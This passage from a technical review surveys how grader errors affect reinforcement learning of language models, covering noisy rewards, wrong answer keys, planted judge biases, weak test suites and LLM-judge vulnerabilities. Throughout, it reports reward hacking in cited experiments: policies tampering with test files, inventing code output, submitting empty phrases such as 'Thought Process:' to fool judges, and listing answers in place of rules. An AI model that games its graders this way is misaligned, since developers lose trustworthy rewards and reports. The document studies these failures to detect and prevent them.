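Cai and colleagues nevertheless report large gains. They trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with the error rates above, and both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards. In a harder test, the grader accepted 20% of incorrect answers. It also rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% of those in other formats, such as decimals. Training without correction lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B over six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward correction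 raised it to 31.2% and with the forward correction to 31.9%. The same model reached 31.6% with an ordinary rule-based grader and no added errors.

The fall without correction is odd, because J was at least 0.35 for every format. Both corrections also replace GRPO's normalized advantage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the error rates. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) uses a related method that weights advantages by an assumed error rate. A higher assumed rate gave slower but steadier progress, and the runs reached similar levels by step 100.

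### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors that stay the same throughout training. They started from a set of math problems that Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built for *Spurious Rewards*. The answer key for these problems consists of wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Zhu and Kang examined 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. The original check had missed them because the problem had several valid answers or the answer was in an unexpected form. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem and a GPT-5 judge to catch equivalent forms, and they checked the judge's decisions manually. This removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems.

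Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own wrong answers as the answer keys, with GRPO, 16 attempts per problem and three passes over the data. It finished 9.0 points below the cleanly trained model on MATH-500, 10.0 points below on AIME problems and 8.5 points below on AMC problems (AIME and AMC are American mathematics contests). It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. The shortfall grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

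However, the training reward averaged 149% higher with the wrong answer keys than with the correct ones, so an engineer who compared the two reward curves would have chosen the worse model.

Suppose the policy answers a problem correctly in 30% of attempts, gives its most common wrong answer in 40%, and gives various other wrong answers in the rest. If the key contains that most common wrong answer, the mean reward starts at 0.40 instead of 0.30. Correct attempts never score, and J for this problem is −0.57. Almost every group of 16 attempts includes at least one that matches the key, so GRPO can regularly reinforce the wrong answer, and the reward can climb towards 1 as the policy gives that answer more often.

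More training doesn't average out the error from a wrong answer key. The key rewards the same wrong answer on every pass, so each pass strengthens that answer. When rewards are reversed at random, later correct rewards usually outweigh a reversed one. Even while a question's reward is reversed, it rewards all wrong answers equally.

Zhu and Kang also tried keys made of random integers from 1 to 1,000. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's within two passes, although the policy should seldom match such a key, and most groups should therefore score all zeros and produce no update. This is possibly because a single lucky match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, so a few rewarded guesses can strongly influence training. This may matter more at the study's learning rate, five times the one Plesner and colleagues used.

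Zhu and Kang tested five modifications of GRPO with half the answer keys wrong, and none helped much. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. One of them was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true error rate. It assumes that every question has the same error rates, but in this experiment a correct answer always failed on questions with wrong keys and always passed on the rest.

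Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version and tested them on a separately corrected set. The models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate.

### Why both results can hold

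"An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough" and "Noisy Data is Destructive" report similar losses at low error rates, despite their seemingly contradictory titles. Flipping 10% of groups lowered scores by 0.6 points on the Python problems, and replacing 10% of keys lowered them by 1.5 points in mathematics. The 1.5-point loss is within the uncertainty of the 0.6-point figure.

Random flips do little harm until they approach half of all verdicts, while wrong keys do some harm from the start. At 50%, random flips do more harm than wrong keys. Flipping the verdicts in half of all groups leaves no signal about which attempts pass the tests, and the score fell by more than 50 points. When half the keys are wrong, the other half still give the right verdict every time, and the score fell by only a few points.

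Which experiment applies to a real training run depends on the source of the run's errors. Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of rule-based graders, which always return the same verdict for the same answer. This objection is fair for errors from answer keys and overly strict tests. But flaky tests and some sandbox failures vary from one attempt to the next, so randomly flipping the rewards of individual attempts matches them more closely.

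The training setup explains other differences. A lack of clipping accounts for part of the losses El Mansouri and colleagues saw, but not for those in Zhu and Kang's runs, which used clipping. El Mansouri and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which lowers the level at which a noisy run settles, while Plesner and colleagues did not. The Python experiment ran for 33 passes, which gave a weakened signal enough time to catch up. A shorter run might not have. Zhu and Kang saw no improvement after three passes.

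### Random rewards

A reward decided by a coin toss is the limiting case of random error. J is zero, so the theory predicts no systematic learning, and Rad and colleagues found almost none in their runs at J = 0. But Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. The effect often did not appear in other model families, such as Llama and OLMo.

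One explanation is clipping. Plesner and colleagues show that when an advantage and its negative are equally likely, the two cancel inside the clipping range, but outside it the update pulls the token's probability back towards the range. With an upper limit of 1.28 on the ratio of new to old probability, a token that starts at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.0128, while one that starts at 0.90 can never reach it because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping therefore holds down unlikely tokens when they rise by chance but not likely ones, which favours whatever the policy already tends to do.

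Clipping can help a model whose usual habits are good, but it doesn't guarantee a gain. Plesner and colleagues used clipping in their runs with 50% flips, and on average those runs ended below the untrained model.

The second explanation is contamination, in which the model had seen the benchmark's problems before this training and the random reward only helped it recall memorized answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. It stayed near its starting level or made small, unstable gains with random or incorrect rewards, and its performance collapsed with inverted rewards.

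*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination alone doesn't explain why models can improve with bad rewards, and that the fit between a model's existing abilities and the task matters more. Where the fit was strong, training was robust to bad rewards. Both models in the study improved on two types of reasoning task even with random rewards.

These explanations are compatible. Clipping can let an uninformative reward change a policy. The model's existing ability determines whether reinforcing behavior that was already common helps, and contamination can make the gain on a familiar benchmark look larger than it is.

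### What a rising score says about the reward

A rising benchmark score doesn't show that the reward was accurate. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, nearly three quarters of the gain appeared even when the reward carried no information about correctness, so only the remaining 7.7 points can count as evidence for the true reward.

To show that a reward caused an improvement, engineers therefore need a control run with the same model and training budget but a reward that is random or depends only on format. The comparison is more convincing if it uses new problems, which the model can't have memorized, and is repeated on a second model family.

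Measuring only first attempts can also miss a decline in performance. Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong answer keys beat the untrained model when each had one try at a problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several. This suggests that training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

A score close to that of a clean run also doesn't show that the grader makes few mistakes. In the Python experiment, the average scores with 10% and 20% of groups flipped were the same to three decimal places, so an engineer could not have used the final score to tell which error rate the grader had.

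## Experiments with planted grader errors that a model can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to trigger a systematic false positive, unlike random flips, which follow no pattern it can learn. To study this, researchers train a policy against a grader with a planted error and use an exact grader to track the intended reward during training.

### Arithmetic with a rigged grader

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. With the exact grader, the intended reward rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9 for both models.

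Some planted errors were false negatives, such as rejecting correct answers that used a common formatting mark. Others were false positives, which rewarded near misses or any answer containing a chosen word. The table gives percent accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Intended reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Normal rise |
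| Random false positives, 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Random false negatives, 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

With systematic false negatives, the training reward starts below the intended reward, and the two meet once the policy has learned to avoid whatever the grader rejects. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every answer in English, so almost all correct answers failed at first. Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving, while OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

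When the policy can trigger false positives, the training reward is higher than the intended reward. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned the reward by about step 50. In most groups, every attempt then got the same reward, so the updates largely stopped and the intended reward stayed at the same level.

When the trigger word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of an otherwise ordinary calculation. When it was "python", the policy wrote code instead of doing the arithmetic and then made up the code's output. Training reward approaches 1 as a policy adopts either word, so an engineer could not tell from the reward curves alone which model had stopped doing the arithmetic.

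These patterns held across three seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The triggers are artificial, though, and the task is much simpler than repairing a code repository.

### Why one error rate can lead to three outcomes

Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong attempts before training. If it accepts them at random, the policy can't raise that share, and the errors only slow training.

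If the grader accepts wrong attempts that open with a polite word, the policy can add the word to any attempt, right or wrong, without penalty. Once it always does so, every attempt passes and accuracy stops changing.

The 5% could also consist of attempts in which the policy writes code instead of doing the sum. If doing the sum gives the right answer 30% of the time, it earns an average reward of 0.30, while writing code earns 1. GRPO therefore makes the policy write code more often, and accuracy falls.

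Youden's J doesn't predict this collapse because it compares how often the grader accepts correct and incorrect attempts, while training favors whichever way of working, with or without code, the grader accepts more often. The theory of random errors predicts collapse when J is below zero, but J can't fall that low if the grader never rejects a correct attempt. With such a grader, if half of all attempts use code and 30% of the others are right, J is still 0.41.

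A grader can do more harm even when it accepts fewer wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. The policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because they had learned to answer too high or too low.

The outcome also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the grader that had ruined both base models worked like an exact grader. But the near-miss grader, which had only held the base models back, made this model collapse at every tolerance except the smallest.

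Real graders may have several errors at once, which can interact. When the researchers combined the "Certainly" trigger with the rule against English, the combined grader only delayed Qwen, because the model switched to Chinese and so stopped writing "Certainly". OLMo collapsed under the same grader.

### Predicting the outcome from the trigger

Egashira and colleagues measure how closely a trigger is associated with success by its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that the exact grader would have given to attempts containing the trigger.

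In the date-bug example, two of eight attempts passed, with advantages of +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure. If the trigger appears in one correct attempt and one failing attempt, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about +0.58. If the trigger appears in two failing attempts, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

Gupta and Joshi multiply this number by the trigger's initial frequency to measure how strongly exact grading would promote or suppress the trigger, averaged over all attempts. The trigger here appears in a quarter of the attempts, so the products are +0.14 and −0.14.

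Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger, to see how the two factors affect training. Each phrase appeared in 5–15% of attempts before training. The products below are calculated from the figures they give for four of the phrases.

| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
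| 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 0.68 |

Gupta and Joshi write that the loss of accuracy follows the product, but these four results fit that claim only loosely. The phrase with the slightly negative product did the least harm, less than either phrase with a positive product. It's safer to consider the two factors separately, as Egashira and colleagues do.

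A frequent trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to cause collapse. In the first row, the trigger phrase came from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. A rarer trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear as the policy learns the task. Triggers that occur more often in successful answers tend to cause a plateau even when they are fairly rare, because ordinary learning makes them more common.

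Neither factor reflects how reliably the grader rewards the trigger. When the "python" grader rewarded only half of the wrong attempts containing the word, the policy did not exploit it, and the intended reward rose almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage. That can't be the whole reason, because conditional advantage is calculated from the exact grader and doesn't depend on how often the false reward is given. More likely, the trigger, which earned about 0.5 on average, stopped being attractive once doing the arithmetic earned more reward.

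At 80%, the Qwen run headed for collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. This fits the same explanation, since Qwen can get more than 80% of these sums right.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a score called *exposure*, which is the share of attempts that show a pattern before training, multiplied by the rate at which the grader wrongly accepts that pattern. Suppose each step has 256 attempts. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time produces about 3.1 false rewards per step. One that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time produces about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the more common pattern sooner, even though the grader wrongly accepts the other at a higher rate.

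The flaws in this study were real weaknesses of language models used as judges, such as accepting a bare claim that the answer is correct. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy had made such claims in only 19 of 174,760 attempts, so the researchers planted the habit by mixing examples into its fine-tuning data.

The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 33 main runs that started from this data. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone predicted this pattern in six runs, and frequency alone in two. Exposure doesn't predict what happens afterwards, and in some runs the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

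Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of attempts at these problems, so an accepted exploit received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, the judges accepted 61–67% of attempts, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

### How often to consult a trusted grader

A trusted grader may be too expensive to use throughout training. Egashira and colleagues tested whether using one occasionally would be enough by switching from the faulty grader to the exact one at regular intervals.

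Using the exact grader on one step in ten turned the plateaus into something close to a delay. With the "python" trigger, the same schedule only slowed the collapse. Using the exact grader on every second step prevented the collapse, but this saves at most half the cost of trusted grading.

In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty grader then passed every attempt, which produced no update, so the policy learned only from the steps with the exact grader. Under this schedule, the reward curve also splits into two levels, staying near 1 on steps with the faulty grader and showing the intended reward on steps with the exact one.

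### Planted biases in model judges

Many tasks have no exact answer, so trainers use a language model to score each attempt against a list of criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in such a judge. One copy of the judge gave an ordinary score, and a second copy added 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received only the total as its reward.

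The researchers tried four features on instruction-following and health-advice tasks. They dated the start of exploitation to the step by which the total score had clearly diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had clearly become common among top-scoring answers. The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

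| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploited from step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | Polite tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health advice | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health advice | Fixed format | Never | – | – |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
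| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Polite tone | Never | – | – |

In the six exploited runs, the training reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. Training without a planted bias gave benchmark scores of 47.4 for health advice and 33.3 for instructions, higher than in any of the biased runs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already correlates with good answers. The two self-praise biases, which correlated with failure, took longest to appear but lowered benchmark scores the most. A clean reward curve for the first 400 steps would therefore have been poor evidence that the judge was safe. With only six exploited runs, the link between odds ratio and timing is suggestive at best.

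How fast exploitation spread once it began depended partly on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The format bias was also the only one that spread slowly. When a policy exploits such a bias gradually, the reward curve rises smoothly and looks much like ordinary learning.

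Scores from another model judge may not reveal the damage. The model trained to praise itself on the instruction tasks scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers, while the model trained without the planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also favored some of what the training rewarded. Their measure of the intended reward, the ordinary score, has a related weakness because it also comes from a language model.

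### Exploits inherited from fine-tuning data

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn to exploit the grader from these solutions.

The task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy returned a solution file and a test file, and the trainer ran that test file to assign the reward. The policy could therefore earn the reward by tampering with the test or the problem, which is an access error rather than a wrong verdict. A separate check against the original puzzle recorded the intended reward.

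Of eight models trained directly on this task, two learned to tamper, and their intended reward levelled off. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the returned test. This is a common way to filter such data, but o4-mini had tampered with the files in about 1.2% of these solutions.

All six models almost never tampered when reinforcement learning began, so a check at that point would have missed the problem. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began to exploit the reward within 100 steps, and at the peak they tampered in 80–90% of attempts. Their training reward rose while their intended reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B hardly tampered, even though it was fine-tuned on the same data.

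Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of tampered examples. They fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples each, with 5%, 10% or 20% tampered. Higher shares led to earlier exploitation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the tampering rate eventually reached about 80% at all three shares, while in the two Qwen models the final rate was lower at 5% than at the other two shares.

The habit carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a model-based monitor flagged 3% of the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions as exploits, compared with 38% of the model's passing solutions after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the puzzle. These figures are approximate because the monitor's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial.

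The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and many real training systems don't let the policy edit its tests. The broader evidence is also limited. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used Qwen models, and they note that several central results come from a single seed.

Khalifa and colleagues fixed the inherited exploits by removing the tampered solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Tampering then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the intended reward rose to about 0.78. This filtering required an exact check of every solution, done once before training began.

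## Experiments with the natural errors of existing graders

When researchers plant an error in a grader, they decide how easily a policy can trigger it. Nobody designed the errors in existing test suites, answer checkers and model judges, so training against these graders is more like an ordinary training run. The results range from almost no harm to collapse.

### Training on weak tests and on stronger ones

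MBPP, the set of short Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, has about three tests per problem. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests for each. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained the same model with the original tests as the grader and then with only the extra tests, keeping everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the experiment, recording the main hypotheses and the rules for judging them before the data existed.

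Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using eight attempts per group, no KL penalty and five random seeds for each grader. Both versions then attempted 292 held-out problems, which Zhang always scored with extra tests. This scoring should slightly favour the version trained with extra tests.

The average training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. In the runs with the original tests, about 50.0% of attempts passed both sets of tests and another 8.8% passed only the original ones, for an average reward of about 0.588. The average with the extra tests was 0.504. The two policies wrote code of similar quality, but it received a higher reward under the original tests.

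On the held-out problems, the model trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the weak tests (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). Zhang had set out to test whether the weak tests lowered the score by 1.5 points or more, and the interval rules that out. However, both models scored only about 2 points higher than the untrained model, so a loss of 0.74 points would still be more than a third of the gain from training.

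### What the extra reward paid for

An attempt that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones may be a false positive, or the extra tests may be at fault. Zhang used written rules to audit all 2,821 such attempts from the main runs and found that the code was wrong in 1,342 (47.57%). The 95% interval is wide (36.4% to 60.5%) because the errors cluster in a few tasks.

Most of the others failed because of the extra tests. The task in one problem is to find the longest run of capital letters in a string. Its reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have a wrong expected answer, such as 0 for "Aaa". Another problem specifies whole numbers as input, but three of its extra tests use decimals. Some correct programs were too slow for the large inputs. Zhang first estimated the share of wrong code at 68.84%, but the estimate fell as the audit uncovered more of these faults.

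The extra tests therefore have false negatives of their own, so the 0.20-point gap is between two imperfect graders. A grader without errors might have done better than both.

The error rate was also low. The original tests accepted about 18% of the attempts that the extra tests rejected, and roughly half of those acceptances were correct. Youden's J was therefore at least about 0.8, and even the theory of random errors predicts only slightly slower learning at that value. The small loss fits that prediction, but it doesn't show that using much weaker tests would be harmless.

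### Predicting the leaks from 16 samples

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on each. A task's *leakiness* is the share of the programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If 10 of the 16 pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4.

This score predicted fairly well which tasks would give undeserved reward. Across 216 tasks, its rank correlation with the share of rewarded training attempts that were apparent false positives was 0.80, and controlling for task difficulty hardly changed it. On the 77 tasks that the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were apparent false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

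Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

| Measure | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of leakiness with apparent false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of apparent false positives on leaky tasks, in points | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Apparent false positives with truly wrong code | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
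| Advantage of extra tests on leaky held-out tasks, in points | +1.60 | −1.39 | Positive, but uncertain |

The first three rows agree across the models, though Zhang audited the Llama programs less thoroughly. In the last row, training on the weak tests seemed to hurt Qwen's performance on held-out tasks that were also leaky, but five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap, and the DeepSeek result went in the opposite direction. The audit can therefore show where a grader will give too much reward, but these data don't show that the model gets worse at similar tasks.

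A leakiness score of zero is weak evidence when the untrained model rarely passes. In each model family, one task scored zero, yet more than half of its rewarded attempts in training were apparent false positives. Each zero was based on four or fewer passing samples. The method also needs a second, stronger test suite, which many task sets lack.

Where a second test suite exists, researchers can use the results to choose which tasks' tests to fix. Fixing the tests of the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the apparent false positives in the Qwen runs.

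### Why the wrong programs did not spread

Apparent false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of the Qwen runs and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. Their share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek, and Zhang saw no growth in fresh 800-step runs of these two models either. A fairly small increase would have been detectable in the longer DeepSeek runs, but a rise of about four points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

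The weak tests sometimes pushed the policy towards wrong code. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt was an apparent false positive, so those attempts received all the positive advantage. In groups that also contained correct programs, the apparent false positives and the correct programs got the same reward, so GRPO gave them the same advantage.

The policy also wasn't repeating a single trick, since all 55 wrong programs on one heavily affected task were different. The untrained models already made the same mistakes. On 9 of the 11 tasks Zhang checked, their false positives gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' false positives did. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models were already making, and that training didn't teach the models to exploit the tests.

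### Correct answers that a checker rejects

Rule-based checkers that compare mathematical answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, whereas weak tests mostly accept wrong solutions. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often correct answers are rejected on Big-Math-RL-Verified, a training set of more than 250,000 problems. They sampled four answers to each problem from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and checked them with Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker.

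The checker rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models independently judged 87,000 of these (38.5%) to be correct. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found only one wrong answer. Ordinary language in the answer or the key caused the most wrongful rejections, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

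The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't the false-negative rate, which is a share of correct answers. Given a sample of about a million answers, that rate was probably nearer 10%.

The problem was worse in training. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems and rechecked every attempt afterwards. On average, about 20% of attempts were correct answers that the checker had rejected. The researchers had selected problems with low pass rates, which may have contributed, because a pass rate can be low either when the problem is hard or when the checker rejects correct answers.

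Early in training, the checker marked every attempt wrong on 50% of problems, while the language models did so on only 35%. About 15% of problems therefore looked unsolvable even though the policy solved them at least occasionally.

TinyV, the repair that gives the paper its name, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised the average benchmark score from 51.82 to 54.46 and made each training step about 6% longer. They also note that the paper gives no false-positive rate for TinyV. This matters because rechecking rejected answers can only add passes, including undeserved ones.

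### Adding a model judge

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of repair and then tried to improve it. In tests that involved no training, rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones. The researchers therefore built a hybrid grader that uses a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge only the answers that the rules reject.

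They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems. The best average score over six benchmarks was 55.0 with rules alone and 57.3 with the hybrid grader, which took 25.7% more training time. Training longer with the rules didn't close the gap. On general science questions, where the rules recognized only 47% of correct answers, the hybrid grader's lead grew to 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise reports that a strong model judge matters most when answers are hard for rules to compare.

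Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to grade answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

The grader did worse in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers had GPT-4o grade fresh answers to 1,000 training questions as a stand-in for the intended reward. The training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's until about step 450, then surged, and GPT-4o's later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The best checkpoint scored only 55.6, barely above the run with rules alone, and training eventually collapsed.

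To see which judges had this weakness, Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer. The fine-tuned judge accepted 29.5% of the empty symbols on average. At that rate, a policy earns more reward by submitting empty symbols than by attempting any problem it solves less than 29.5% of the time. It can earn even more by choosing the symbols that pass most often.

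The untrained judge accepted 23.6% of the same symbols, yet no policy exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the loophole. Luck may also have mattered, because a policy has to happen to produce such an answer before training can reinforce it.

One model judge, xVerify-3B-Ia, accepted only 0.2% of the empty symbols. When it served as the judge in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. It gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning makes a judge easier for an answer to influence. They also suspect that a judge trained on plain verdicts learns to ignore superficial features.

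### A phrase that passes as an answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports that LLM judges accepted answers with no content, although they were given the reference answer. Some accepted a single colon, and others accepted openings that models often write before they start reasoning, such as "Thought Process:".

According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted such answers 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, and o1 6.0%. In a training run against a vulnerable judge, 94.26% of the policy's outputs ended up as "Thought Process:". A judge this vulnerable gives a high reward to a policy that has stopped attempting the questions.

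Zhao and colleagues retrained judges on answers cut off after the opening words and labelled as wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, this brought the false-positive rate on such opening phrases down to about 0.1%, but nobody tested the retrained judges in reinforcement learning. A policy might find other phrases that the retraining didn't cover.

Whether a run collapses can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment in which ten runs on mathematics problems differed only in their random seed. Five collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. A single healthy run would therefore have been weak evidence that the judge was safe.

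### A logic checker that accepts lists

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary program as the grader. Each task describes some trains, with labels showing which ones travel east. The policy has to find a general rule, such as "a train travels east if it has a red car", and write it in a logic language. The grader tests whether the rule labels every listed train correctly.

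A policy can pass this check without finding a rule by listing the answers, such as "train 0 travels east" and "train 3 travels east." The checker correctly verifies these labels but doesn't test whether the output is a general rule.

Helff and colleagues closed the loophole by checking each output against a copy of the task with new names for the trains and cars. A real rule refers to properties such as colour, so it still works on the copy, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because the copy has no train of that name.

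They then trained two copies of the same base model that differed only in the checker used as the reward. With the original checker, the training reward began to diverge from the stricter checker's score at about step 250. Gupta and Joshi put the gap at 3.5 out of 10 by step 500 and classify the result as a plateau, because the intended reward stalled while the training reward kept rising. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the loophole caused the listing, although it comes from one pair of runs on one type of puzzle.

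Finished models take the same shortcut. GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models tested, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the tasks. Some models wrote the list as a rule, so a quick reading might miss it.

### What separates the harmless cases from the collapses

The most important difference is whether one behaviour earns undeserved reward on every task. "Thought Process:" could pass as the answer to almost any question, so every batch reinforced the same two words. A Python function that mishandles one unusual input can pass the weak tests of its own task, but the same mistake earns no reward on the other 249 tasks.

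The reward for honest work also matters, as it did with the planted "python" trigger. An empty phrase earns more on average than honest answers if the judge accepts it more often than the policy answers correctly. On a leaky MBPP task, a correct program always earns the full reward, so a wrong one can at best equal it. Unlike producing an empty phrase, writing a program that passes three tests also takes much of the skill that a correct program needs, and reinforcing it may preserve that skill.

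The logic puzzles fall in between. Listing the trains works on every task and becomes more attractive as the real rule gets harder to find. But the policy must still read the task and copy the labels accurately, and it can keep solving easier tasks by finding the real rule.

Whether a grader is a program or a model doesn't explain these differences. The logic checker is a deterministic program with a loophole that works everywhere, while xVerify is a model that resisted exploitation. Model judges are still generally riskier, because they grade free text and many features of that text can affect their verdicts.

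*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which exploitable grader errors cause an update to raise the grader's reward while lowering correctness. It also proposes adjusting the update using correctness labels from an audit of some attempts. In contextual bandits, which are simple one-step choice problems, this adjustment reduced exploitation and improved correctness.

### Scale and horizon

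The reassuring result for weak tests comes from short runs of small models. Zhang's 2,821 apparent false positives were 8.82% of all attempts, which implies about 32,000 attempts over the five Qwen runs, or 16 per step. Each of the 250 tasks therefore came up only about three times in a run, or about six times in the 800-step runs, compared with about 33 times in Plesner and colleagues' experiment on similar problems. A wrong program that the tests accept earns its reward each time the task comes up, so with so few repeats the model has little chance to learn to produce it.

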